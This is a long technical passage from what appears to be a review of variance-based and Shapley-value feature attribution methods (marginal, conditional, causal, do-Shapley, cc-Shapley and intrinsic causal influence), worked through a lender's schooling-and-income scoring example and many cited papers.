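An auditor can find out what the lender's program does with schooling without any data on applicants. She can enter different values for schooling while keeping income fixed, and she will see that the score never changes. This result doesn't depend on how schooling and income are related among real people, because she chose the values herself.

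### Inputs as the causes of the output

The auditor's experiment contains the best argument for removing the dependence: the causes of a program's output are the numbers it receives. Janzing and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on feature relevance, express this as a causal graph. Each true feature of an applicant has an arrow to the matching input, and each input has an arrow to the output. No arrow runs from one input to another, so any correlation between inputs comes from the true features. An intervention on some inputs cuts the arrows into them and leaves the other inputs at whatever values the true features give them. For any set of inputs T, therefore,

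E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_−T)]

where X_−T, the inputs outside T, keeps its ordinary joint distribution. The expectation on the right is unconditional, and researchers often call it the marginal expectation. It can differ a lot from the conditional one. If the auditor learns that an applicant's schooling is one standard deviation above average, she expects a score of 0.6, because the applicant's income is probably high too. If she types that schooling into a randomly chosen applicant's form, she expects a score of 0.

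Since no causal link between schooling and income enters the formula, it gives the same answer in all three causal stories.

Janzing and colleagues were responding to SHAP, a software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to explain single predictions with Shapley values. SHAP was defined with conditional expectations, which are hard to compute, so the software approximated them with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal expectations were in fact the right quantity. They also tested both versions numerically on linear functions, where they took the correct attribution of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. The marginal values were closer to this product on both simulated normal inputs and smartphone sensor data. But for a linear function the marginal Shapley value is exactly this product, so the test only measures how far the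 conditional values lie from the marginal ones, and the case for marginal expectations rests on the causal argument.

### Drawing every input independently

The formula gives the average output for one setting of the inputs. Computing a Sobol index also requires a distribution of settings, and the simplest choice is that of a randomised experiment, in which the analyst draws each input independently from its own marginal distribution. Running the model on these draws and computing the classical indices from the results gives the product-of-marginals indices.

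When the inputs are made independent, the classical theory applies in full. The terms of the decomposition are uncorrelated, the Sobol indices sum to 1, and every hybrid point in the pick-freeze method is an ordinary draw from the input distribution. The indices are also causal for the function, because the experimenter sets the inputs at random. The closed index of A measures how much the average output varies from one setting of X_A to another.

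An unused input always has a total index of zero, because redrawing it never changes the output. In the running example, the closed and total indices are both 0 for X1 and both 1 for X2. The proportional marginal effects are also 0 and 1, but deriving them requires a limiting argument.

Drawing every input independently removes all dependence among the inputs, whereas the formula of Janzing and colleagues keeps the dependence among those outside the fixed set T. The two approaches can give different results when there are three or more inputs. For example, suppose Y = X1 X2 X3, where the inputs are standard normal, X2 and X3 have a correlation of 0.6, and X1 is independent of both. If we set X1 to 1 and leave the joint distribution of X2 and X3 unchanged, the average output is E[X2 X3] = 0.6. If we draw all three inputs independently, the average output at X1 = 1 is 0. Both averages are causal,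 but the first comes from an intervention on X1 alone and the second from an intervention on every input.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examines the same choice for Shapley values. Drawing each absent feature separately from its own marginal distribution produces more unrealistic inputs than drawing the absent features jointly, but the analysts in the study rated the explanations from separate draws the clearest.

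### The variance that the indices divide

The price of independent draws is that they change the output's variance. The table uses inputs with unit variance and a correlation of 0.6.

| Model | Observed variance | Variance with independent draws | Shares of X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X2 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Y = X1 + X2 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Y = X2 − 0.5 X1 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

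For Y = X1 + X2, the observed variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. Drawing the inputs independently removes the 1.2 that comes from their covariance, so the indices divide only the remaining 2. In the last row, where the lender deducts points for schooling, the variance that the indices divide is almost twice the variance of real scores. Product-of-marginals indices therefore cannot show how much of the variation in actual scores is due to schooling, because they divide the variance of scores for imaginary applicants whose schooling and income are unrelated.

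One can keep the marginal expectations and still divide the observed variance. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of games that includes this option. The value of a coalition S is the variance of E[f(x_S, X_−S)] as x_S varies over its real distribution, so the value of the full coalition is the observed variance. For Y = X1 + X2, with unit variances and a correlation of 0.6, each input alone has a value of 1 and the two together have a value of 3.2, so each has a Shapley value of 1.6. An input that the model doesn't use adds nothing to any coalition, so it receives 0.

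The problem arises in the third model, where X1 alone is worth 0.25, X2 alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth only 0.65. The Shapley values are −0.05 and 0.70, or shares of about −0.08 and 1.08, the same as the covariance shares for this model. X1's value is negative because a coalition can now lose worth when an input joins it.

### True to the model or true to the data

By 2020, each kind of Shapley value had supporters who regarded the other as a mistake. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They called marginal values true to the model because they credit only the inputs the model uses, and conditional values true to the data because they spread credit among correlated inputs.

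Their example for the first aim was a logistic regression trained to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their means. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default far more than following the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed because the log odds are linear in the features, so resetting a feature to its mean changes them by its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is its marginal Shapley value. The experiment also changes one field at a time while the others stay fixed, whereas a real change in an applicant's life might affect several fields.

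For the second aim, Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a regression method that tends to keep only one of several correlated variables. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, since the lasso may have dropped some of them and kept correlated genes instead. But when they used an elastic net, which tends to keep correlated variables together, the model itself spread weight across correlated genes. The advantage of conditional values in this task therefore depends partly on how the analyst fits the model.

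Chen and colleagues also trained a linear mortality model without body mass index, then applied both methods to it. The marginal method assigned body mass index no credit, while the conditional method assigned it some. The researchers suggest that conditional values could therefore expose a model that relies on a sensitive feature through its correlates, though they add that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

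Later causal work has mostly supported the marginal approach. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows that with two features the conditional Shapley value is the average of two causal attributions, one assuming that X1 causes X2 and the other assuming the reverse. The same algebra applies to shares of variance. In the running example, the first assumption gives X1 a share of 0.36 and the second gives it 0, which average to the Shapley effect of 0.18. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach is unsound because it infers causation from correlation, in both directions at once. This is a strong objection to reading 0.18 as a causal share, but it does not apply to reading the closed index as a gain in prediction, which assumes no causal direction.

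The marginal version has a causal meaning only for the model's output. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure in the model raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream would not cause more drownings. They prove that a non-zero average effect of an input identifies a direct cause of the real outcome if, among other conditions, the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities, no relevant variable is unobserved, and no feature is a consequence of the outcome. A lender can rarely be sure that all these conditions hold.

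Software mostly uses the marginal version. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use marginal expectations by default. The paper develops confidence intervals for the conditional version, which it describes as the right one for identifying which features carry information about a prediction.

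### Perturbations that the analyst randomises

In some applications the inputs are independent because the analyst made them so. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, explain why a network assigns a photograph to a class. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so they divide the image into regions and draw an independent random number between 0 and 1 for each region. A value of 1 leaves the region unchanged, a value of 0 replaces it with a baseline such as black, and values in between fade it. They compute Sobol indices for these random mask values rather than for the pixels, with the network's score for the class as the output.

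Because the analyst sets the masks at random, classical theory applies without any assumption about photographs, and each index describes a causal effect. Fel and colleagues estimate total indices with Jansen's formula and find interactions from the gap between total and first-order indices. In a picture of a lynx, for example, the tips of the ears affect the network's output mainly when an eye is also visible.

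The index measures the effect of fading a region of a particular image towards a particular baseline. Blurring the region instead of blacking it out is a different intervention and may give a different index. Masked images also look unlike anything in the training data. To avoid this, *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) switches off parts of the network instead of covering parts of the image, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) fills the covered regions with photorealistic content.

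Other work on images randomises the conditions under which a camera takes the picture. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) digitally varied the brightness, rotation and tilt of an image of a weld and computed the Sobol indices of a defect-detection network. On their own, tilt accounted for 0.37 of the variance, brightness for 0.17 and rotation for 0.11, while interactions accounted for the remaining 0.35.

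In a second experiment, Bahr and colleagues changed the physical scene shown to a network that BMW uses to check the emblems on its cars. Using an adjustable lamp and an angle scale, they photographed an emblem under 100 combinations of light and angle. Brightness had an index of 0.23, rotation 0.37 and their interaction 0.40. Because they intervened on the scene, these indices measure the effects of real lighting and real rotation on the network's output. The indices depend on the ranges they chose, 0 to 7,000 lux for brightness and up to half a turn in either direction for rotation. In a factory where the lamps hardly vary, brightness would account for much less of the variance in the output.

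### Input combinations that never occur

The main objection to breaking the dependence is that it forces the analyst to run the model on impossible inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that takes both sex and pregnancy status as inputs. Shuffling pregnancy status among the patients makes the model predict for pregnant men. The paper criticizes permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy falls when one shuffles a feature's values, but product-of-marginals indices also require running the model on impossible inputs.

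Hooker and Mentch's simulations show how this distorts a ranking. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each have a weight of 1, and the first two have a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 observations. The linear regressions ranked the features correctly, but the forests and networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

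A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depends only on x1, and x2 is a correlated feature with no effect. Where there are data, the forest's predictions depend only on x1. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree extrapolates from whichever part of the data it happens to reach, and the forest's predictions also depend on x2. Shuffling x2 moves many points into those corners, so x2 looks important. Applying the same procedure to the true function correctly gives x2 no importance, so the error comes from the forest's extrapolation.

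Extrapolation also makes deliberate deception possible. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. In this attack, a model can decide every real case by race but behave differently on unrealistic inputs, so that marginal Shapley values attribute nothing to race.

How serious the objection is depends on which function the analyst wants to explain. If a forest responds to x2 in the empty corners, it does use x2, and an auditor worried about strange or manipulated applications should want to know that. A scientist who uses the forest to approximate nature has no interest in those corners. For a physical simulator, the equations may hold well outside the observed range, so that independent draws do little harm. But a combination of inputs may also violate a physical constraint, which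 makes the output meaningless. Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical problem that analysts can at least partly fix, and the conditional approach as flawed in principle. That view seems hasty for constrained inputs, because more data will never show how a model should score an impossible input, such as a pregnant man.

### Staying close to the data

Several methods keep the evaluation points realistic. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) compares three. One converts every feature to a normal scale, predicts each feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts back. Another replaces feature values with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that imitate their joint distribution. If a normal distribution describes the dependence after the conversion, both of these methods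 produce points with the same distribution as the data.

Restricting the draws also changes what permutation importance measures. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect model and squared-error loss, permutation importance with restricted draws is twice the numerator of the ordinary total index, which keeps the dependence. Unrestricted shuffling gives twice a different quantity, which is zero only if the model does not use the feature. For Y = X1 + X2 with a correlation of 0.6 between the inputs, half the mean squared difference in Y is 1 when X1 is redrawn freely and 0.64 when it is redrawn from its distribution given X2.

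The same holds for a method that can deal with hard constraints. Jansen's squared-difference formula still gives the ordinary total index of A under dependence if one draws the replacement values X′_A freely but multiplies each squared difference by the weight

p(X′_A, X_−A) / [p(X′_A) p(X_−A)]

where p is the probability density. The weight is 1 everywhere if the inputs are independent and 0 for any combination that cannot occur, so the model never has to run there. In Owen and Prieur's example with three allowed points, the point (1,1) has weight 0 and drops out. The analyst obtains a valid total effect for constrained inputs, but it measures what the other inputs cannot supply, and it is no longer the effect of setting X_A freely.

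The third design of Borgonovo and colleagues, which stays closer to the original aim, changes one input by a short step from an observed point, holds the others fixed, and averages the squared slopes. Each step is a small intervention on one input, so an unused input still receives 0. In the running example, the index is 0 for X1 and 1 for X2. For Y = X1 + X2, it is 1/3.2 (about 0.31) for each input, so the indices do not sum to 1. Slopes over short steps may also miss the effect of a large change.

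Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2019 paper, keep the intervention but average only over outputs from a realistic region Z:

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

This protects against the attack, because the model's behaviour outside Z no longer counts. But the restriction reintroduces some of the dependence. For example, suppose the three allowed points (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) are equally likely and the model is Y = X2. Setting X1 to 1 leaves only (1,0) in the region, so the average output is 0. Setting X1 to 0 leaves the other two points, and the average output is 1/3. X1 therefore appears to have an effect, even though the model doesn't use it. This problem can arise whenever the realistic values of one input depend on another, so an index restricted to the realistic region generally cannot guarantee unused inputs a share of zero.

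### Estimating the index from observational data

Sometimes the analyst cannot run the true mechanism and has only a sample of inputs and outcomes. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, trains a machine-learning model on part of the sample and uses it in place of the mechanism. To compute the index for input X_i, the method sets X_i to one value for every observation in the rest of the sample, averages the predictions, and repeats this over a grid of values. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of the model's predictions when the inputs are left unchanged.

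With independent inputs, this ratio estimates the first-order Sobol index, and Vannucci proves that it converges to that index under certain conditions. With dependent inputs, the numerator breaks the dependence while the denominator keeps it, so the ratio is neither a product-of-marginals index nor a closed index, and it can exceed 1. For the lender who deducts points for schooling, the numerator for income is 1 and the denominator is 0.65, so the index of income is about 1.54. For Y = X1 + X2, each input has an index of 0.31, and the two sum to 0.625 even though the model has no interaction.

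Vannucci tests the method on a case with six independent background variables. A seventh variable, X7, is 0.7 times their sum plus noise, and the outcome is 3 X7 plus noise. The background variables have indices close to zero, as they should if the index measures only direct effects on the outcome. The average index of X7 is 1.09 with neural networks, 1.05 with boosted trees and 0.65 with random forests.

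The values above 1 must come from estimation error. The true function uses only X7, so the numerator and the denominator are equal and the correct ratio is exactly 1, whatever the dependence between the inputs. Vannucci attributes the values to this dependence, which does remove the upper limit in general but cannot explain them here.

The low value for random forests probably has a different cause. Each split could choose from only two of the seven variables, so many trees had to use the background variables as substitutes for X7. Setting X7 while holding the substitutes fixed therefore moves the prediction less than it should. Each substitute has little effect by itself, and much of the missing variance lies in its covariance with X7, which the numerator leaves out.

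## Indices based on intervening on features in the world

The auditor's test shows how the lender's program uses schooling, but not whether funding another year of school would raise people's scores. If schooling raises income, the extra year would raise scores through higher income, an effect that product-of-marginals indices leave out.

Some researchers therefore argue that a feature's share should reflect how the output changes when the feature itself changes, including its effects through other features.

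### The case for changing the feature itself

Anyone who plans to act on a feature needs to know its total effect. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) also argue for counting indirect effects because people count them when explaining things. If only direct effects count, a genetic marker that acts entirely through other features gets no credit, although most people would call it a cause.

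Their main example is a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values attribute both predictions to the temperature in nearly the same way. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December, and the season influences the temperature. Causal Shapley values attribute the predictions to both season and temperature, and they explain the two days differently.

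To compute causal Shapley values, take one case with feature values x and let the worth of a coalition S be

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The value of a set of features S is the average output when one sets the features in S to their values in the case being explained and lets the other features change in response. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to this value over all orders of setting the features.

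The applicant with X1 = 1 and X2 = 1 has a score of 1. In the first story, where schooling causes income, setting only her schooling gives an expected score of 0.6. Setting her income, with or without her schooling, gives 1. Schooling therefore adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.3, and income's value is 0.7. In the other two stories, setting her schooling leaves her expected income at 0, so schooling's value is 0 and income's is 1.

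In all three stories, conditional Shapley values would give her schooling 0.3 and marginal ones would give it 0. Only the causal version depends on whether more schooling would have changed her score, which is the best reason to prefer it. Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct part, from changing the feature while the distribution of the others stays the same, and an indirect part, from the resulting change in that distribution. The indirect part accounts for all of schooling's 0.3.

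Heskes and colleagues deliberately drop the distinction that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum drew between a program's inputs and the true features.

### do-Shapley values and their axioms

Often the outcome to be explained is a real-world one that no program computes. In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) give the example of a streaming company that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts and reported bugs contribute to whether customers stay. They use the same formula but replace the model's output with the real outcome Y, so that v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], and call the results do-Shapley values.

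They justify the formula with four axioms, taking the mean of Y to be zero:

- The contributions sum to E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected outcome when one sets every feature.
- A feature contributes nothing if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whichever other features one also sets.
- Two features contribute equally if setting either one always has the same effect on that distribution.
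- For any group S, the contributions of its members add up to roughly E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. More exactly, the contributions are the best weighted least-squares fit to these expectations over all groups.

Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only contributions that satisfy all four axioms. The theorem is stronger than a direct application of Shapley's result because it does not assume in advance what a coalition is worth. But the axioms refer to do-interventions, so anyone who doubts that shares should be based on interventions will not find the axioms persuasive. They are more useful for ruling out conditional Shapley values as causal measures, since these can credit a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

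### From one prediction to a share of variance

Causal and do-Shapley values explain one case at a time. They divide the difference between one applicant's expected score and the average score, and this difference averages to zero over all applicants. In the first story, schooling contributes 0.3 X1, which is positive for people with more schooling than average and negative for people with less. These contributions also average to zero, so their average does not measure how much schooling matters.

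Janzing and colleagues turn the idea into a division of uncertainty by replacing the expected output with the uncertainty that remains after an intervention. If variance measures the uncertainty, the remainder for a set T is

U(T) = E[ Var(Y | do(X_T = x_T)) ]

where the outer average runs over the values x_T that occur in the population. A coalition is then worth the reduction Var(Y) − U(T), and the Shapley formula divides the whole variance.

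In the running example, setting income always fixes the score, so U(X2) = 0. The stories differ in what happens when one sets schooling.

| Story | Variance left after do(X1) | Share of X1 | Share of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| X2 causes X1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z causes both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first story, setting schooling removes 0.36 of the variance if it is set first and nothing if it is set second, for an average of 0.18. In the other two stories, setting schooling removes nothing in either order. The shares equal the Shapley effects in the first story and the product-of-marginals indices in the other two.

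Unlike Shapley effects, these shares can be negative, because setting a feature can increase the variance, whereas learning its value never increases the remaining variance on average. For example, suppose the lender deducts points for schooling (Y = X2 − 0.5 X1, with variance 0.65) and Z causes both features. Giving everyone the same schooling raises the variance by 0.35, to 1, if schooling is set first, and lowers it by 0.25 if schooling is set second. The average reduction is −0.05, so schooling's share of the original variance is about −0.08, the same as its covariance share.

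### Back-door paths

The causal graph shows when observing and intervening give different answers. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A path is a series of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from X1 to Y starts with an arrow into X1. An open back-door path produces an association between X1 and Y that is not an effect of X1.

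The second story has the back-door path X1 ← X2 → Y, and the third has X1 ← Z → X2 → Y. Observing an applicant's schooling gives information about her score through these paths. The intervention do(X1 = x1) deletes the arrows into X1, which removes these paths. In the first story, only the path X1 → X2 → Y carries association. The intervention leaves it intact, so E[Y | X1 = x1] and E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] are both 0.6 x1.

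In the first story, income also has a back-door path, X2 ← X1 → Y, if the lender deducts points for schooling. Applicants whose income is one standard deviation above average have an expected score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, because they tend to have more schooling. Raising a randomly chosen applicant's income to that level does not change her schooling, so her expected score is 1.

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. Learning that an employee has a degree changes what we expect her age to be, but granting her a degree does not change her age. To find the effect of a degree, one must therefore average over the ages of all employees, instead of the ages of those who have degrees:

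E[Y | do(E = e)] = E_A[ E[Y | E = e, A] ]

### Sobol indices in Bayesian networks

Using a graph does not by itself make an index causal. A Bayesian network consists of a graph and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents. The arrows encode which variables are conditionally independent, but they need not point from cause to effect.

Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, compute Sobol indices in such networks. They divide the variance of the expected outcome given the observed values of the inputs, which leaves out any noise in the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. One of their examples, about damage to a reinforced concrete beam, has 16 inputs with three levels each, or about 43 million combinations. Their algorithm uses the network's structure to sum over these combinations quickly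 and exactly, without visiting them one by one.

Before doing so, it links any two parents of the same variable and drops the directions of all the arrows. This doesn't change the indices, because they depend only on the joint distribution. Networks with the arrow X1 → X2 or X2 → X1 can represent the same distribution, and both give schooling a closed index of 0.36. But the variance version of causal Shapley values gives schooling 0.18 under the first graph and 0 under the second.

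In the concrete example, the inputs have no parents in the graph and are therefore independent. If the graph is also causally correct, the indices describe effects. The same is true when the inputs are uncertain entries in the probability tables. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) handles this case by adding each uncertain entry to the network as a new parent.

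Applied work can easily overinterpret first-order indices. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) learns a network from data, computes first-order indices from it, and describes them as capturing both direct and mediated influences. The indices also capture associations along back-door paths, so in the common-cause example schooling would have an index of 0.36 despite having no influence on the score.

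### Credit for an exact copy

Suppose schooling determines income exactly, so that X2 = X1, and the score is still X2. Setting either feature fixes the score. Each feature therefore removes all of the variance if it is set first and none if it is set second, so each receives one half.

Janzing and colleagues object that income only passes on what it received from schooling, so the whole contribution should be attributed to schooling. They propose a different measure, the intrinsic causal contribution, which does this. The objection is more serious if the analyst records more intermediate steps. If two successive copies of schooling lie between schooling and the score, each of the three variables is assigned a third of the contribution, although the process has not changed.

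A defender can answer that the copy does have an effect, since a cash payment would raise someone's income, and therefore her score, without changing her schooling. Janzing and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate sense of influence. They point out that if three authors write a document in turn, the third may blame the second for not correcting the first author's errors. So the half share correctly averages what interventions would do, but it misstates where the variation came from.

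### Orders that follow the causes

Another way to deal with the copy is to restrict the orders over which the Shapley value averages. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects. If schooling causes income, schooling must come first, and an exact copy of schooling adds nothing after it.

This gives up Shapley's symmetry property, which requires equal shares for two features that add the same amount to every coalition. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is undesirable here. Two features usually meet its condition when each determines the other, and an analyst who knows which one is the cause may then want to give it all the credit. The other three properties still hold for any weighting of the orders. Reversing the rule to put effects before causes favours immediate causes over root causes.

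Frye and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but its asymmetric value was the largest of any feature, at about 3% of the model's accuracy. This is because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

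Their method still uses conditional expectations, so when neither feature causes the other, it can credit a feature for an association that comes from a common cause. In the running example, its variance shares for schooling and income are 0.36 and 0.64 in the first story and 0 and 1 in the second. In the third, the causal knowledge rules out neither order, so the method returns the ordinary Shapley effects of 0.18 and 0.82, even though the association that gives schooling its share comes entirely from Z.

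Heskes and colleagues conclude that replacing observation with intervention is enough, and that restricting the orders is a separate choice with a drawback. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, and 0 otherwise. For a prediction of 1, each coin has a Shapley value of ¼. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second makes the asymmetric values jump to 0 and ½, since the first coin alone gives no information about the output. Causal Shapley values do not jump, because a very weak arrow hardly changes the effect of any intervention.

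This instability matters in practice because very weak arrows are the hardest to confirm or rule out from data. Heskes and colleagues still think asymmetric values may be preferable when the causes have a clear order in time, since people then tend to give most of the credit to the root cause. They call for user studies of how well causal Shapley values meet people's needs.

### Predicting a cause from its effects

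So far the features have been causes of the outcome, but in medicine, models often predict a disease from the symptoms it causes. Researchers call this anti-causal prediction, and Martin and Haufe argue that existing causal Shapley methods handle it badly.

In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to find out whether he has diabetes (Y = 1), but the patient has eaten breakfast. If C is the carbohydrate in grams and U is noise, then

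G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + U

The patient's breakfast is independent of whether he has diabetes, but it helps interpret his glucose test. If his glucose is 133 and he ate the average 60 grams of carbohydrates, the probability of diabetes is about one half. If he ate 85 grams, with the same glucose, the probability falls to about 2%, because the breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates appear to protect against diabetes.

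Statisticians call C a suppressor variable because knowing it removes noise from another feature, G. In the graph C → G ← Y, G is a collider, a variable where two arrows meet. The path between C and Y is closed unless we condition on G, and conditioning on G makes C and Y dependent.

Neither intervention-based measure gives the attributions Martin and Haufe want. Neither feature causes diabetes, so both do-Shapley values are zero, even though the glucose reading is clearly informative. Causal Shapley values explain the model's output, which the features do cause, but they again give carbohydrates a negative value.

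Martin and Haufe propose causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley. They observe the feature under study and intervene only on the others, so that feature j adds

E[Y | X_j, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)]

to a coalition S. Setting the glucose level cuts the arrow from C to G, which leaves the breakfast with no link to diabetes and a value of zero. The glucose reading keeps its credit.

However, the rule treats the feature under study differently from the rest, so the values lose Shapley's symmetry and generally do not sum to the total. The method also requires a known causal graph and two fitted models for every feature and coalition, which limits it to a small number of features.

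The criticism of causal Shapley values is fair if the reader wants to learn about diabetes, but weaker if she wants to understand the model, which does lower its prediction when carbohydrates go up and glucose stays the same. Eating more breakfast would also raise the glucose reading, and on average the two effects on the prediction cancel. Carbohydrates get negative credit only from the ordering that fixes the glucose reading before changing the breakfast. The variance version would still give carbohydrates a share above zero, though a share of variance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

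### Computing do-Shapley values

The worth of each of the 2^d coalitions is a separate causal effect. Jung and colleagues derive a formula for these effects in terms of observational data and estimate its parts. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single structural causal model on the data and simulate every intervention in it. The simulated effects are correct if the graph is correct, the data and graph together determine the effects, and the trained model reproduces the joint distribution. The trained equations need not match the true ones.

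They also save work by noticing that many coalitions have the same worth. In the chain A → B → Y, setting A doesn't affect Y once B is set, so {A, B} is worth the same as {B}. In random graphs where any two variables had a 10% chance of an arrow between them, this removed close to 90% of the evaluations as the number of features approached 20. The gain was smaller in a test with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, which took 21 minutes and 14 seconds instead of 26 minutes and 1 second.

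There is no gain if every feature is a direct cause of the output. This is common for trained models, because every feature a model uses is a direct cause of its prediction. Parafita and colleagues reply that modellers should leave out features that add nothing once the others are known.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds all groups of equivalent coalitions directly from the graph. It computes exact values in time proportional to the number of groups, which lies between roughly d and 2^d. If there are too many groups to evaluate, the algorithm samples distinct ones, and as the budget approaches the number of groups, its error falls several orders of magnitude below that of earlier estimators. The same grouping should work for the variance version, because equivalent interventions give the output the same distribution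 and therefore the same variance.

Witter and colleagues also prove that the data and graph determine the do-Shapley values if and only if they determine the effects of setting each feature alone, so an analyst needs d checks instead of up to 2^d. The researchers tested their methods on 156 datasets, but learned the graphs from the data and treated them as true. The tests therefore show that the computation is accurate, but not whether the graphs are correct.

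Analysts who lack a full graph can use the method of Heskes and colleagues, which needs only a partial causal order of groups of features and a judgment, for each group, about whether hidden common causes or mutual influence explain the remaining dependence. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes causal and asymmetric Shapley values from this information. The choice between the two explanations can change the result substantially. If an analyst puts schooling and income in one group and attributes their dependence to a hidden common cause, schooling's share of the variance is 0 and income's is 1. If she chooses mutual influence, the shares are 0.18 and 0.82, and she cannot tell from the data which choice is right.

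## Indices based on the variation each input adds itself

Intervention-based Shapley shares assign half the credit to an exact copy of an input, because fixing the copy removes all the variation that passes through it. Noise-based measures assign the copy no credit, because they credit each input only with the variation it adds itself and assign inherited variation to the causes it came from.

### Delays that a train adds and delays it passes on

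An example from Janzing and colleagues shows why someone might want such indices. Each delayed train passes its whole delay on to the next, which adds its own. Suppose trains A, B and C, in that order, add independent delays with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1 minutes. The delay of train C then has a variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the railway wants to know how much of it each train added.

Holding train B's delay constant would remove 13 of the 14 units, because B carries A's delays as well as its own. Holding A's delay constant would remove 9. Averaging over the two orders of intervening on A and B gives A 4.5 units and B 8.5. B then looks almost twice as important as A, although A produces more than twice as much variance as B adds itself.

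The 13 units matter to a railway that can send train B off on time whatever happens to A. But most railways can only repair the faults that make each train late. Repairing all of A's faults would remove 9 units, and repairing all of B's would remove 4. The right shares for deciding which faults to repair are therefore 64% for A, 29% for B and 7% for C's own faults.

Saha and colleagues illustrate the same comparison with a relay race. To find runner B's contribution to a late finish, they compare the actual finish with one in which B passes on the delay he inherited and adds none of his own. The comparison makes sense for a single race, the average of many races, or the variation between races.

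Gao and Zhao base their argument on who deserves credit. If one video on a platform is an unauthorised copy of another, the creator of the original deserves all the credit for what both videos achieve. Similarly, a weather presenter who reads out a computer model's forecast deserves none of the credit for its accuracy. In both cases the two variables are identical in the data, so we can justify dividing the credit unequally only by knowing which one copies the other.

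PyWhy's *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, a guide to the open-source library DoWhy, defines intrinsic causal influence as the part of an upstream variable's influence that the variable does not inherit from its parents. PyWhy's *Estimating intrinsic causal influences in real-world examples* notes that this can differ greatly from the effect of an intervention. For example, a rescaled copy of another variable may have the largest interventional influence on the target but no intrinsic influence. Intrinsic measures are therefore unsuitable for choosing which variable to intervene on.

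### Rewriting the output in terms of noise

To separate added variation from inherited variation, we substitute the structural equations into one another. In the first story of the running example, where schooling causes income, we start from the output and replace each feature with its equation until only noise terms remain:

Y = X2 = 0.6 X1 + 0.8 N2 = 0.6 N1 + 0.8 N2

The substitution always ends because the causal graph has no cycles. The noise terms are independent by assumption, so the classical decomposition applies to them even though the features are correlated. The variance of Y is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the shares are 0.36 for schooling and 0.64 for income.

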